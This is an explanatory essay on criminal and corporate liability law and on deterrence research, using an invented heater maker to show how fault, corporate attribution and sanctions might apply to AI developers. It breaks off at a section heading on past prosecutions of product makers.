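# Criminal and corporate liability for dangerous technology: lessons from product safety, medicines and firearms for AI developers

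## What must be proved to convict a company or its executives?

Criminal liability for dangerous products lets a state prosecute a company, or a person who runs one, over harm that the company's products cause or help someone else to cause. Prosecutors have used it against makers of cars, aircraft, food and medicines, though injured customers sue such companies far more often than states prosecute them. The question of criminal liability now arises for AI developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence models and control their safeguards. A user can plan a crime with a chatbot's help, and an AI agent, a system that runs code, uses websites or takes other actions over many steps with little human direction, can break the law without being told to.

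Almost all the law that would decide such cases predates the technology and applies to every kind of company, and it differs between countries. American federal courts have convicted companies for their employees' crimes since 1909. Britain rewrote its rule on corporate guilt in 2023 and again in 2026. In 2024, two judges of Australia's highest court took up a new theory of how a company can intend something.

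### Criminal and civil cases

A death from a defective product can lead to two court cases. In the civil case, the family sues the maker for compensation and has to show that its claim is more likely true than not (the "balance of probabilities"). In the criminal case, the state prosecutes and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction brings a fine, prison for an individual, or court orders such as probation under an outside monitor. Civil penalties combine features of both. A regulator brings the case and the state keeps the money, but the lower standard of proof applies and no one is convicted.

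Civil and criminal liability also differ in what insurance covers. A maker's insurer normally pays the compensation that a civil court awards, and the company treats the premium as a cost of business. Liability policies generally exclude criminal fines, and courts in many places would refuse to enforce a policy that covered them, though insurers often pay an executive's legal costs while the case is running. A conviction can also shut a company out of government contracts. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the new British rules, lists this among the consequences that may hurt a company more than the fine.

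### Conduct, result and fault

A prosecutor has to prove each element of an offence. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers to crimes involving generative AI, begins with the two traditional elements, a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind (the fault element, or *mens rea*). A failure to act can count as the wrongful act only if the person had a legal duty to act, such as a duty to carry out a recall.

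Some offences, such as manslaughter, also require proof that the defendant's conduct caused a particular result. The conduct must be a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it, and a legal cause, meaning that it is also close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. If a faulty part starts a house fire, the part is a but-for cause of the damage. But if a burglar had tampered with the part the night before, a court might decide that the burglar, not the manufacturer, legally caused the fire. Both kinds of causation can be hard to prove when a product is one influence among many. Endangerment offences avoid this difficulty because the crime is complete once someone creates a serious risk, whether or not harm follows.

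An invented case illustrates the fault element. Calder Heating sells a plug-in room heater with a thermostat that can stick. One sticks overnight, the casing catches fire and a tenant dies. The versions of this case that follow differ only in what people at Calder knew or wanted.

Suppose first that they knew nothing and had taken every care. Calder can still be guilty of a strict liability offence, which requires no proof of fault for at least one of its elements. If a statute makes it a crime to sell a heater that fails the electrical safety standard, the prosecutor only has to prove that Calder sold the heater and that it failed the standard. Calder's careful testing helps only if the statute includes a due diligence defence. Strict liability offences are rare among serious crimes but common in the regulation of food, medicines, pollution and workplaces.

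Now suppose that Calder never tested the thermostat overnight, though any competent maker would have, and that nobody considered the risk of fire. Civil negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, while criminal negligence requires a gross departure from that standard, bad enough to deserve punishment. On these facts, the charge would be negligent homicide in many American states or gross negligence manslaughter in England.

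Recklessness also requires proof that someone was aware of the risk. If a product manager learns from a test report that some thermostats will stick and start fires, and ships the heaters anyway because a redesign would miss the winter, the manager has consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Every heater carries some risk of fire, and every large manufacturer can estimate how many of its products will hurt someone, so awareness of a statistic is not enough. The prosecutor must also show that the risk was unjustifiable, meaning that going ahead was indefensible given what the manager knew.

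In some places, consciously endangering someone's life is enough for a murder conviction. Just Security cites a California case, *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which two large dogs killed a neighbour. There had been around thirty earlier incidents, and the owner had ignored repeated advice to muzzle and train the dogs. The trial judge thought second-degree murder required knowledge of a high probability of death, while an appeal court thought awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The state's supreme court rejected both readings and required awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. The case is extreme, and it is some distance from that of a product manager who knows a product's failure rates, because the warnings were about two particular dogs that the owner personally walked.

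The next, stricter requirement is knowledge, which can mean awareness of a fact, such as that the heaters contain the defect, or near certainty about a result, such as that somebody will die. Most ordinary American offences require only awareness of the facts that make the conduct criminal, not knowledge that a law forbids it. A few regulatory offences also require "wilful" conduct, which means that the defendant knew it was unlawful. Courts treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of the facts, as a way of proving knowledge, so a manager who suspects a problem and tells the laboratory to stop sending reports can still be found to have known about it.

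Purpose is the most serious mental state. For example, the manager wants the tenant dead and sends a heater rigged to burn. Hardly any case about a commercial product looks like this, but purpose still matters to manufacturers because American law usually requires it to find one person guilty of helping with another's crime.

### Whose fault counts as the company's?

So far one manager has held all the relevant knowledge, but in a real company it tends to be spread among several people. Suppose a test engineer at Calder knows the thermostat sticks, a complaints clerk knows about six scorched carpets, and the director who approves another year of sales has heard of neither. Between them, Calder's employees had enough information to recognise the danger, but countries differ on whether that makes the company reckless.

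American federal law uses vicarious corporate liability. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), prosecutors charged a railway and its assistant traffic manager with paying illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that an employee's crime could not be its own. Since then, a company has been guilty of crimes that its employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The employee's rank makes no difference, and a company policy against the conduct is not in itself a defence. If the engineer at Calder falsifies a safety test to get a shipment out on time, both the engineer and Calder are guilty of the fraud.

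State law is often narrower, and states bring most homicide prosecutions in the United States. Many states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, a template the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a high-ranking manager authorised or recklessly tolerated them.

Vicarious liability still needs one employee who committed the whole offence, and Calder may have had no such employee. The collective knowledge doctrine is meant to fill that gap, and its main authority is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports required by law for withdrawals of that size. The appeal court upheld an instruction to the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees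 knew. On that approach, Calder knew both that the thermostat stuck and that its heaters were burning carpets.

Critics object that combining innocent pieces of knowledge attributes to the company a guilty mind that no person ever had. They also read the case more narrowly than its reputation suggests, because the offence required wilfulness as well as knowledge, and there was evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In 2010 a federal appeal court in Washington refused to let collective knowledge prove the mental element even in a civil fraud case. The objection is strongest for recklessness, which requires someone to decide consciously to run a risk. Neither the engineer nor the clerk made that decision, even if what they knew can be combined.

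English law began with the opposite approach. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop charged full price for washing powder that a poster advertised at a discount, because the store manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager's fault was not Tesco's. A company was guilty only through its "directing mind and will", which in practice, as Slaughter and May note, meant members of the board. Prosecutors could use this rule against a family firm whose owner did everything, but it was close to useless against a large organisation that delegated its decisions. Criticism of this weakness eventually led Parliament to act.

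Reform came in stages. For deaths, the test under a 2007 statute is whether the way senior management ran the organisation was a substantial part of a gross breach of duty. From 2010, a series of "failure to prevent" offences made companies liable for bribery, then for helping with tax evasion and later for fraud by people acting on their behalf, unless the company could show that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to stop it. From 26 December 2023, a company also became guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes committed by a "senior manager", according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*, another law firm's note.

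Parliament has since extended this liability beyond economic crime. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June 2026, makes an organisation guilty of any offence under UK law that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. Job titles are not decisive, and regional managers or heads of business divisions could qualify.

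The British rule goes further than the American one because the prosecutor need not show that the manager meant to benefit the company. A firm can therefore, in theory, be guilty of a fraud against itself. But the British rule is also narrower, since the offender must be senior and must have committed the entire offence personally. The head of Calder's heater division could make the company guilty, but the engineer and the clerk could not, separately or together. Good procedures are no defence under either rule. Nobody knows how aggressively prosecutors will use the new section, and by May 2026 they had brought no cases under the 2023 version.

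Australia has gone furthest towards finding fault in the organisation itself. Under its federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can show that a company authorised or permitted an offence by proving that it had a "corporate culture" that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach. This culture includes the practices people actually follow, even when they differ from written policy.

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has a more developed version of the idea, which she calls systems intentionality. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that a company has no natural mind and so shows its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices it uses. She gives the example of a cook following a recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a machine beats the eggs or a bored assistant folds in the flour. If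 pancakes come out instead, the cook may plead a mistake, but the plea stops being believable if this happens every week and the cook never changes the recipe. Bant would put the burden of showing a mistake on the company.

The High Court of Australia took up this reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil penalty case about a private college. The college enrolled students online through recruiters on commission, and the government lent the students their fees. The college knew that some recruiters misled people into enrolling. Two checks limited the damage. The college's own staff telephoned students, and the college automatically withdrew those whom nobody could reach before the loan took effect, which had been about half of the students recruited. In September 2015 it replaced the staff call with one that the recruiter set up and sat in on, and it stopped the automatic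 withdrawals. Monthly revenue rose from about A$326,000 in August to A$18.9 million in December.

The college said that it had never intended the recruiters to misbehave. Justice Edelman distinguished intending a thing from wanting it. A fugitive who boards a flight from London to Manchester intends to go to Manchester, even if the fugitive does not want to be there. Likewise, the college did not want unsuitable enrolments for their own sake, but its new system used them as the means to higher profit. The regulator did not have to find an individual who had chosen that means. Justice Gordon reached a similar result by inferring the college's aim from the system's design, particularly the removal of controls that the college knew to be effective.

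Applied to Calder, this reasoning could establish liability where both the British rule and ordinary vicarious liability fail. A company that cancels its overnight fire test, pays its staff by the number of heaters shipped and changes nothing as complaints arrive has arguably shown what it was prepared to accept. However, Bant herself describes the court's endorsement as partial, and the case concerned a consumer statute that refers expressly to a "system of conduct". Her proposal that the company should have to prove a mistake would be harder to defend in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to disprove an innocent explanation. Edelman and Bant also disagree about scope. Edelman spoke of systems built with the authority of senior people, while Bant thinks that test would let a company disown a bad practice that its bonuses and training had encouraged for years. English law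 has not settled the matter. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, finds no stable framework there for fault spread across an organisation.

### How an executive becomes guilty

Even when a company is guilty, the prosecutor has to prove each manager's guilt separately. The most direct way is to show that the manager took part in the crime. A manager who signs a false safety certificate has committed fraud as an individual, whether or not the company profited or a superior gave the order.

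An executive can also be guilty of aiding and abetting, or complicity, which is guilt for another person's crime through intentional help or encouragement. Even slight help can be enough. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, cites an English judgment that gives the example of a man who answers "oh goody" on hearing that a friend plans to kill his wife. The main limit on liability is the mental element. American courts generally require both an act of assistance and the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, so knowing what a customer or colleague is doing is not enough, even when combined with indifference. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the crime and the intention that someone carry it out. A separate body of case law covers how these rules apply to businesses that sell guns or online services to criminals.

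Two older cases show what an accomplice has to know. In *Giorgianni v The Queen* (1985), the brakes failed on a truck that an employee was driving, and prosecutors charged the employer as an accomplice to dangerous driving causing death. Australia's High Court quashed the conviction. The employer had to know that the brakes were defective, and believing that they probably or possibly were was not enough, although the employer did not have to foresee the death. In *Callow v Tillstone* (1900), an English vet carelessly certified bad meat as sound and a butcher put it on sale. The butcher could be convicted without proof of fault, but carelessness was not enough to convict the vet as an accomplice, so helping with an offence can require a more culpable state of mind than committing it.

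An accomplice need not know that the law forbids the conduct. In *Productivity Partners*, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company argued that he had not realised the changes were "unconscionable", the word in the statute. He had not designed the changes, but he oversaw them, and he knew the risks and what the two checks were for. The High Court of Australia held him liable from the first day.

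Finally, executives can be liable because of their position. Many British safety statutes make a director guilty of the company's offence if the director consented to it, turned a blind eye or let it happen through neglect. In the United States, the responsible corporate officer doctrine allows courts to convict a manager who had the power to prevent certain public welfare offences, without proof that the manager took part in them or knew about them. The doctrine applies mainly in cases about food and medicines.

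### Why large cases rarely reach a verdict

Most large American prosecutions of companies end in a negotiated settlement, and many of those are deferred prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, the prosecutor files charges but agrees to drop them after a fixed period, often about three years, if the company pays a penalty, admits the facts, reforms its procedures and commits no further crimes. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but the prosecutor files no charges.

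Both sides have reasons to settle. An American company has few defences once one employee's guilt is clear, and it fears the conviction more than the fine. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had almost ceased to exist by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. For prosecutors, trials of companies are slow, expensive and easy to lose. Just Security gives the example of two couriers. UPS paid $40 million to settle allegations about parcels from illegal online pharmacies, while FedEx went to trial over similar allegations and the government abandoned the case after four days. Settlements mean that courts seldom rule on the law of corporate fault, so some of the rules above rest on a few old or unusual judgments.

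A British judge must find that a deferred prosecution agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, whereas American judges have little power to refuse one. British agreements are also largely limited to economic crimes such as fraud and bribery, and Parliament did not extend the list when it widened corporate criminal liability in 2026. Slaughter and May expect that, for other offences, prosecutors will have to choose between a full prosecution and no action, and that some will choose no action. Prosecutors would probably face that choice in a British safety case against Calder.

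### Why the AI system is not in the dock

A company is artificial, but the law can convict it because legislatures and courts have given it legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. It also owns assets that a court can seize and has managers whom the court can order to change course. AI systems have not been given legal personhood, so they cannot stand trial in the same way. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe AI under current American law as property, which bears no duties and so incurs no liability, and they cite statutes in Idaho and Utah that expressly deny it personhood. Krook reaches the same conclusion about the UK, adding that an AI system lacks the legal capacity to act and the guilty mind that an offence requires.

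A prosecutor must therefore attribute the conduct and the fault to a person or a company. The systems approach may make that easier than the older rules, because Edelman's version expressly counts "the actions of automated processes" as the company's own when they arise from a system its senior people authorised.

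## Does prosecution make companies safer than lawsuits and fines do?

The main practical argument for prosecuting companies is that fear of punishment should make them take more care. Lawsuits and regulators' fines also give companies a reason to take care, and they are usually easier to win than prosecutions, so the argument holds only if prosecution adds to the deterrence they provide. Economists have worked out fairly clearly when it could, mainly when the threat of losing money is too weak. It is much less clear that it does in practice, and hardly any of the research concerns dangerous products.

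### How an expected sanction works

The standard model comes from the economist Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which treats crime as a choice in which people weigh what they could gain against what they could lose. The threat they face is the expected sanction, which is the probability of suffering the sanction (p) times its size (S). Under this model, a company takes a safety precaution if it costs less than the amount by which it lowers the expected sanction.

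Suppose Calder Heating, the fictional heater maker, could fit a cut-out switch to its whole range for $3 million. The switch would reduce the chance that a heater starts a fire doing $50 million of harm from 10% to 2%. That would prevent $4 million of expected harm (8% of $50 million), so the switch is worth its price.

Calder may still leave out the switch. Investigators cannot always trace a fire to its cause, so suppose Calder would have to pay for only half the fires it starts. Its expected payment is $2.5 million without the switch (10% × 50% × $50 million) and $0.5 million with it. The switch therefore reduces Calder's expected payment by $2 million but costs $3 million.

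In the model, a higher sanction can make up for the fires that nobody traces. If Calder has to pay $100 million whenever it is held responsible, the switch saves it $4 million, the same as the switch is worth to everyone else, so Calder fits it. In general, the right sanction is the harm divided by the probability of having to pay for it. Calder's calculation is the same whether the $100 million is a criminal fine, a civil penalty or damages. American civil courts can already award punitive damages on top of compensation, so nothing in the model so far favours prosecution.

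### When the company cannot pay

If Calder is worth only $40 million, a $100 million sanction deters it no more than a $40 million one, because either would take everything the company has. The switch then saves Calder $1.6 million (4% of $40 million), and increasing the sanction won't change that.

Shavell (1986) analysed this difficulty formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A defendant is "judgment proof" when it cannot pay what a court says it owes. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear power station, where an accident could cost billions. The company may build a plant that is not worth the risk and spend too little on running it safely. Shavell notes that a drug with bad side effects or a batch of spoiled food could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise. A developer whose AI model contributed to a disaster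 might be in the same position.

The problem is smaller when civil liability depends on negligence. If fitting the switch counts as reasonable care, Calder would owe nothing after fitting it. The switch would then remove the whole 5% chance of having to pay, instead of cutting it to 1% as it does under strict liability. Calder would therefore fit the switch if it had at least $60 million to lose, compared with $75 million under strict liability. Shavell proved more generally that some companies with too little money to take proper care under strict liability will still take it under negligence. With only $40 million to lose, however, Calder would leave the switch out under either rule.

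The law could require companies to carry liability insurance, which those with few assets have little reason to buy voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering the $70,000 that would otherwise fall on the victims. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the risks it creates, and an insurer that can check for a cut-out switch can charge less to companies that fit one. But insurers can't easily check some kinds of care, such as how well a power company trains its operators. In that case, a fully insured company might train them less than an uninsured one that could lose all its assets.

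Direct safety regulation avoids the problem if the regulator knows what to require. Shavell's last suggestion is criminal liability, because people who would not take enough care when only their assets were at stake might do so for fear of prison. He adds that criminal punishment is expensive for society.

*No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981), a law professor's study of how to punish companies, describes a related limit called the "deterrence trap". A company that could pay for all the harm it does may still be unable to pay a fine large enough to make up for a low chance of being caught. Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of being caught. The fine would have to be at least $12.5 million to deter it, which is more than the company is worth.

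The trap matters more often when companies can easily hide their crimes. Coffee thought that economists overestimated how easily corporate crime is detected because they had studied price-fixing, which involves several companies and many employees and tends to leave suspicious patterns in prices. Safety offences can stay within a single company, and people who buy an unsafe or carcinogenic product often never learn what they were exposed to. Coffee also doubted that many companies could pay a fine of $100 million, but large companies have since paid criminal fines in the billions. For the richest companies, the limit on what they can pay matters mainly when the potential harm is enormous or the chance of detection is tiny.

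Very large fines have another drawback, which Coffee called "overspill". The money comes from shareholders, and employees and customers also lose if the company shrinks or closes, though hardly anyone in these three groups was involved in the offence. Judges who see this may be unwilling to impose the fine the formula calls for.

### Punishing the people who decide

Prison avoids the limit on fines because it does not depend on what anyone can afford. It also addresses the possibility, left out of the basic model, that the managers who make a company's decisions want different things than its shareholders do.

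Coffee illustrates the conflict between a company's interests and a manager's with a middle manager who has to meet a profit target. A crime that would meet the target has a 40% chance of being discovered, which makes it a bad risk for the company. But if the manager obeys the law and misses the target, he has a 50% chance of being dismissed, so he may well choose the crime. Head offices encourage this when they set demanding targets and leave the methods to the divisions. Coffee concluded, largely from case reports and press accounts of the 1970s, that most corporate crime, including the worst safety offences, originates with lower and middle managers.

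In theory, a company that faces large enough penalties will control its own managers. But the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1993 that this may not be sufficient. An employer that has to pay for the harm its employees cause will want to discipline the careless ones, but usually the most it can do is dismiss them. If the threat of dismissal doesn't make employees careful enough, there is a case for the state to punish them as well. American prosecutors seem to have acted on a similar idea. Mark Cohen, another economist, found that between 1984 and 1990 they convicted individuals more often when the company could not afford to compensate for the harm.

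Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, also doubts that financial incentives alone are enough, since civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on how managers behave. Buell sees managers as attractive targets for prosecution because of their power over everyone else in the company.

The threat of prison still depends on p. Suppose the Calder director in charge of heaters would lose a $50,000 bonus by spending $3 million on the switch, and that leaving out the switch raises the chance of a fire by eight percentage points. If half of fires led to the director's conviction, the risk of prison would rise by four points, and the director would give up the bonus as long as prison seemed at least as bad as losing $1.25 million. Most people would probably think it was. But convicting an individual requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and usually proof of what that person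 knew. If only one fire in twenty led to a conviction, the director would give up the bonus only if prison seemed at least as bad as losing $12.5 million. A severe sentence that prosecutors can rarely obtain may therefore deter less than a modest one they can obtain often.

The calculation also assumes that managers weigh the likely punishment before they act. Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which business people accepted greater risks when deciding in small groups than when deciding alone. One interpretation is that people in groups become more optimistic, so they underestimate the danger. Safety decisions also involve judgment. Engineers who persuade themselves that a defect is tolerable may not think they are committing an offence, in which case the length of the possible sentence would hardly affect their decision.

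Coffee still thought that prosecutors should not ignore the company. They can often use the same evidence to convict both the manager and the company, sometimes in one trial. When both face charges, each has a reason to give evidence against the other in return for leniency.

### The case for leaving companies to the civil courts

Several economists and lawyers accept the argument for punishing individuals but see little point in convicting the company. A company cannot go to prison, so its main punishment is a fine, and a civil court could order it to pay the same amount after a cheaper trial with a lower standard of proof. If a regulator can win more cases for the same money, companies that break the law are more likely to be penalised, and a civil penalty may deter them more than a criminal fine of the same size.

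Fischel and Sykes (1996), in *Corporate Crime*, argue that a legal system with appropriate civil remedies does not need corporate criminal liability, and that such liability causes serious overdeterrence, meaning that companies spend more on avoiding harm than the harm would cost. Suppose that a much richer Calder would lose $300 million after a traced fire, through damages, a criminal fine and cancelled government contracts. It would then pay up to $12 million for a switch that prevents $4 million of expected harm. It might also stop making heaters, even if its customers would rather have them.

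Khanna's *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation* reports that earlier studies, including some of Khanna's own, gave little reason to think that corporate criminal liability deters much more than civil liability does. *Corporate Crime Legislation* (Khanna 2004) offers a political explanation for why legislatures keep passing such laws anyway, which is that the laws sometimes shift criminal liability from executives to their companies. On this view, anyone who thinks that companies get away with too much should want less corporate criminal liability, more civil liability for companies and more liability for managers.

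Fischel and Sykes's argument depends heavily on the word "appropriate", because civil penalties can replace criminal ones only if they are large enough and someone brings the cases. Many statutes cap the penalties a regulator can seek, and victims who do not know what injured them will not sue. Police and prosecutors can search premises and press individual employees to cooperate, so a criminal investigation may uncover things that a civil one would miss. These are reasons to think prosecution helps in some cases, but a legislature could fix some of these problems by raising the caps and giving regulators stronger powers.

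Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, disagrees with the economists who would rely on civil fines. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen says that prosecuting companies is still necessary, even though Arlen also identified one of the most serious problems with doing so.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

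Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, points out that a company which investigates its own employees prevents some offences, because employees expect to be caught. It also produces evidence about the offences that still happen, and prosecutors can use that evidence against the company. Under American vicarious liability, good policing does not excuse the company.

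Suppose staff in Calder's laboratory falsify ten safety certificates a year. The government discovers one in ten of them and fines Calder $5 million each time, so Calder expects to pay $5 million a year. An internal audit team would reduce the number of false certificates to six, but its files would lead the government to three in ten of those, and Calder's expected fines would rise to $9 million. Calder is better off without the team even if it costs nothing. A larger fine gives Calder even more reason not to have the team. At $10 million a certificate, the team would add $8 million a year to Calder's expected fines instead of $4 million.

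The effect is possible but not inevitable, as Arlen's title suggests. If the team cut the number of false certificates to two, Calder's expected fines would fall to $3 million, and Calder would want the team as long as it cost less than $2 million a year. Only empirical evidence can show which of these cases is more common.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compare the strict rule with systems that reduce the liability of companies that monitor their employees and report what they find. Suppose Calder's audit team finds three of the six remaining false certificates, Calder reports them, and nobody discovers the others. At the full rate, Calder would pay $15 million. If the fine for each reported offence were $1 million, it would pay $3 million, which is less than the $5 million it could expect to pay if it never looked. The reduced fine should not be zero,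 because Calder would then have less reason to prevent the offences.

Several areas of American law had already moved in this direction by 1997. The procedures defence in the British "failure to prevent" offences does something similar, and American prosecutors consider monitoring and reporting when deciding whether to settle. In May 2025 the criminal division of the US Department of Justice went further, saying it would decline to prosecute companies that reported their own misconduct, cooperated fully and put things right, unless there were aggravating circumstances.

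Arlen and Kraakman's approach requires outsiders to judge whether a company's monitoring is real, which is difficult because a company can buy a compliance manual and a training course for much less than it would cost to change how its laboratory works. A generous discount for reporting may also make the offence worth committing. The penalty must therefore be much larger for a company that the government catches than for one that reports, and the government must catch enough companies to make the larger penalty credible. An AI developer that suspected its model had caused harm would face the same choice about whether to investigate and report.

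### What studies of deterrence have found

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) made the most thorough attempt to bring the evidence together, in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. They searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of legal measures against corporate offending, including civil and regulatory violations, and found 265 that qualified. Many of these lacked the data needed to calculate an effect. The rest ranged from surveys of what managers said they would do in an imaginary situation to analyses of pollution records.

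The reviewers calculated a separate average for each combination of type of measure, research design and unit studied (managers, companies or regions). Sixteen of the 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four of those were statistically significant. Two of the four came from regulatory policies, such as inspections, and two from several measures used together. None came from changes in the law alone or from punishment alone.

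The average effect of the law in the five studies that compared companies was about 0.02 standard deviations, which is very small and just short of statistical significance. For punishment, the largest set of company studies was ten that measured correlations, and their average correlation was 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.18). That result is consistent with either no effect or a modest one, so it does not show that punishment doesn't work.

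The review also cannot show whether prosecution works better than civil fines. Its category of punitive sanctions included guilty verdicts, prosecutions, jail sentences and monetary fines, so an average across the category does not separate their effects.

The results for inspections were inconsistent. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large average deterrent effect of 0.87 standard deviations, while 18 correlational studies found a slightly negative one. The reviewers suggest that heavy regulation may provoke some companies into defiance. Another possible explanation is that inspectors visit the worst companies most often, so inspections and violations would be correlated even if every visit did some good.

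Combined measures looked better. Their average correlation with less offending was about 0.10 in five studies of individuals and 0.11 in six studies of companies, both statistically significant. But a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation between companies. All of these studies collected data at a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Some of them added together survey answers about the chances of prosecution and inspection, rather than testing a combined policy. A positive result in those studies could mean only that people who expect trouble of any kind say they will obey the law.

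Two years later, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies, reached much the same result. Regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, and that effect was not consistent across types of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommended regular inspections with some education or cooperation, supported by a mixture of other measures. In a commentary published with the article, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) praised its diligence but noted that most of its tests had limits. Braithwaite had long argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and move up to punishment, and Schell-Busey and colleagues thought their results supported this approach.

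There is reason to doubt the averages. In the 2014 review, studies with weaker designs tended to find stronger deterrence, as did older studies and those that relied on self-reports. The reviewers later criticised their own method in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), which used data from the project to show that averaging is a problem when researchers define "corporate crime" so differently. In 2020, some of the team published a plan for an updated review, *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson).

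Very little of this research is about products. In the 2014 review, 48% of the effects concerned environmental offences, 30% financial offences and 7% workplace safety. Only one effect out of about 159 (0.6%) concerned consumer safety. Applying the results to heaters, let alone to AI models, assumes that managers respond to the threat of punishment for a dangerous design roughly as they do to the threat of punishment for a discharge into a river. They may respond differently, because a factory can often tell whether it has broken the law by measuring its discharge against the limit in its permit, while the makers of a new product may sincerely disagree about whether it is dangerous.

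### Publicity without a prosecution

The clearest evidence that a legal measure can make companies safer comes from workplace regulation and involves no criminal charges. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about employers that broke its rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), the policy required a release whenever the fine was at least $40,000.

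That threshold created something close to an experiment. An employer fined $41,000 has probably done much the same as one fined $39,000, but only the first fine is publicised. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference to measure how publicity affected other workplaces. Because the fines just above and just below the threshold were nearly equal, a difference in how nearby workplaces behaved afterwards could be attributed to the press release rather than the size of the fine.

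Other facilities had fewer injuries and improved their compliance substantially, by 73% according to Duke University, where Johnson worked. The fall in injuries shows that employers did more than improve their paperwork. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between punishments and offences, but the study only measures the effect of publicity in cases near the $40,000 line, not in disasters, and it does not compare publicity with prosecution. A criminal trial also attracts publicity, perhaps more than a regulator's press release, so some of prosecution's effect may come from news coverage. If so, a regulator could get that part of the effect without a conviction and at very low cost.

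The result may also depend on who reads the news. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly responses from their workers, who might ask about their own workplace after learning that one nearby was dangerous. A product maker has to worry about customers, who may be widely scattered and know little about how the product works. The business customers and engineers whom AI developers compete to attract might put similar pressure on them, but nobody has tested this.

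### Do punished companies offend again?

Researchers can also judge prosecution by following companies after they have been punished. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies that tracked companies over time in Europe, Australia and the United States. They found that, as with individual offenders, many companies offend occasionally, some never do, and others offend repeatedly. The oldest of these studies, by the criminologist Edwin Sutherland, followed 70 large American corporations for an average of 45 years. Most had at least one violation, and some had enough to count as chronic offenders.

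These studies provide little evidence about criminal punishment because companies rarely receive it. Companies usually face regulators or civil courts instead, and Kluin and colleagues note that nobody knows how criminal, civil and regulatory enforcement together affect later offending. A regulator may bring a company back into compliance and so reduce the risk of reoffending, or it may annoy the managers so much that they comply less.

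In October 2021 the US deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that roughly 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements in recent years were with companies that had settled with it before. The opioid maker Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2007 and again in 2020. But the percentage does not show that settlements fail, because under vicarious liability a company with 200,000 employees has many opportunities to offend, and its second offence may come from a division that had nothing to do with the first. To learn whether settlements deter, researchers would need to compare reoffending among companies that settled and among similar companies that a court convicted or a regulator fined.

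We have better data on how often prosecutors charge individuals, thanks largely to Brandon Garrett, a Duke law professor who helped create the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a public database of federal cases against companies. Garrett examined deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases, even though the government already had enough evidence to make the company settle. This weakens the argument that the threat of prison, as currently enforced, deters managers, because a manager who leaves out a safety switch is unlikely to be charged even if the company is caught. It also supports Khanna's suspicion that companies sometimes take the blame for their executives.

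Nobody can say how low the overall probability is, because there is no count of undetected offences. Any value of p in a real version of the Calder calculation is therefore a guess. Coffee complained in 1981 that there was not even a rough estimate of how much white-collar crime occurred or how often it led to a conviction. The United States regularly publishes figures for burglaries and robberies, including estimates of those that victims never reported to the police, but it has no equivalent for corporate crime. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that this gap affects enforcement as well as research, because the public sees the figures and demands more policing when street crime rises, but may not notice a rise in corporate crime.

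## When have makers of dangerous products, cars and aircraft been prosecuted?

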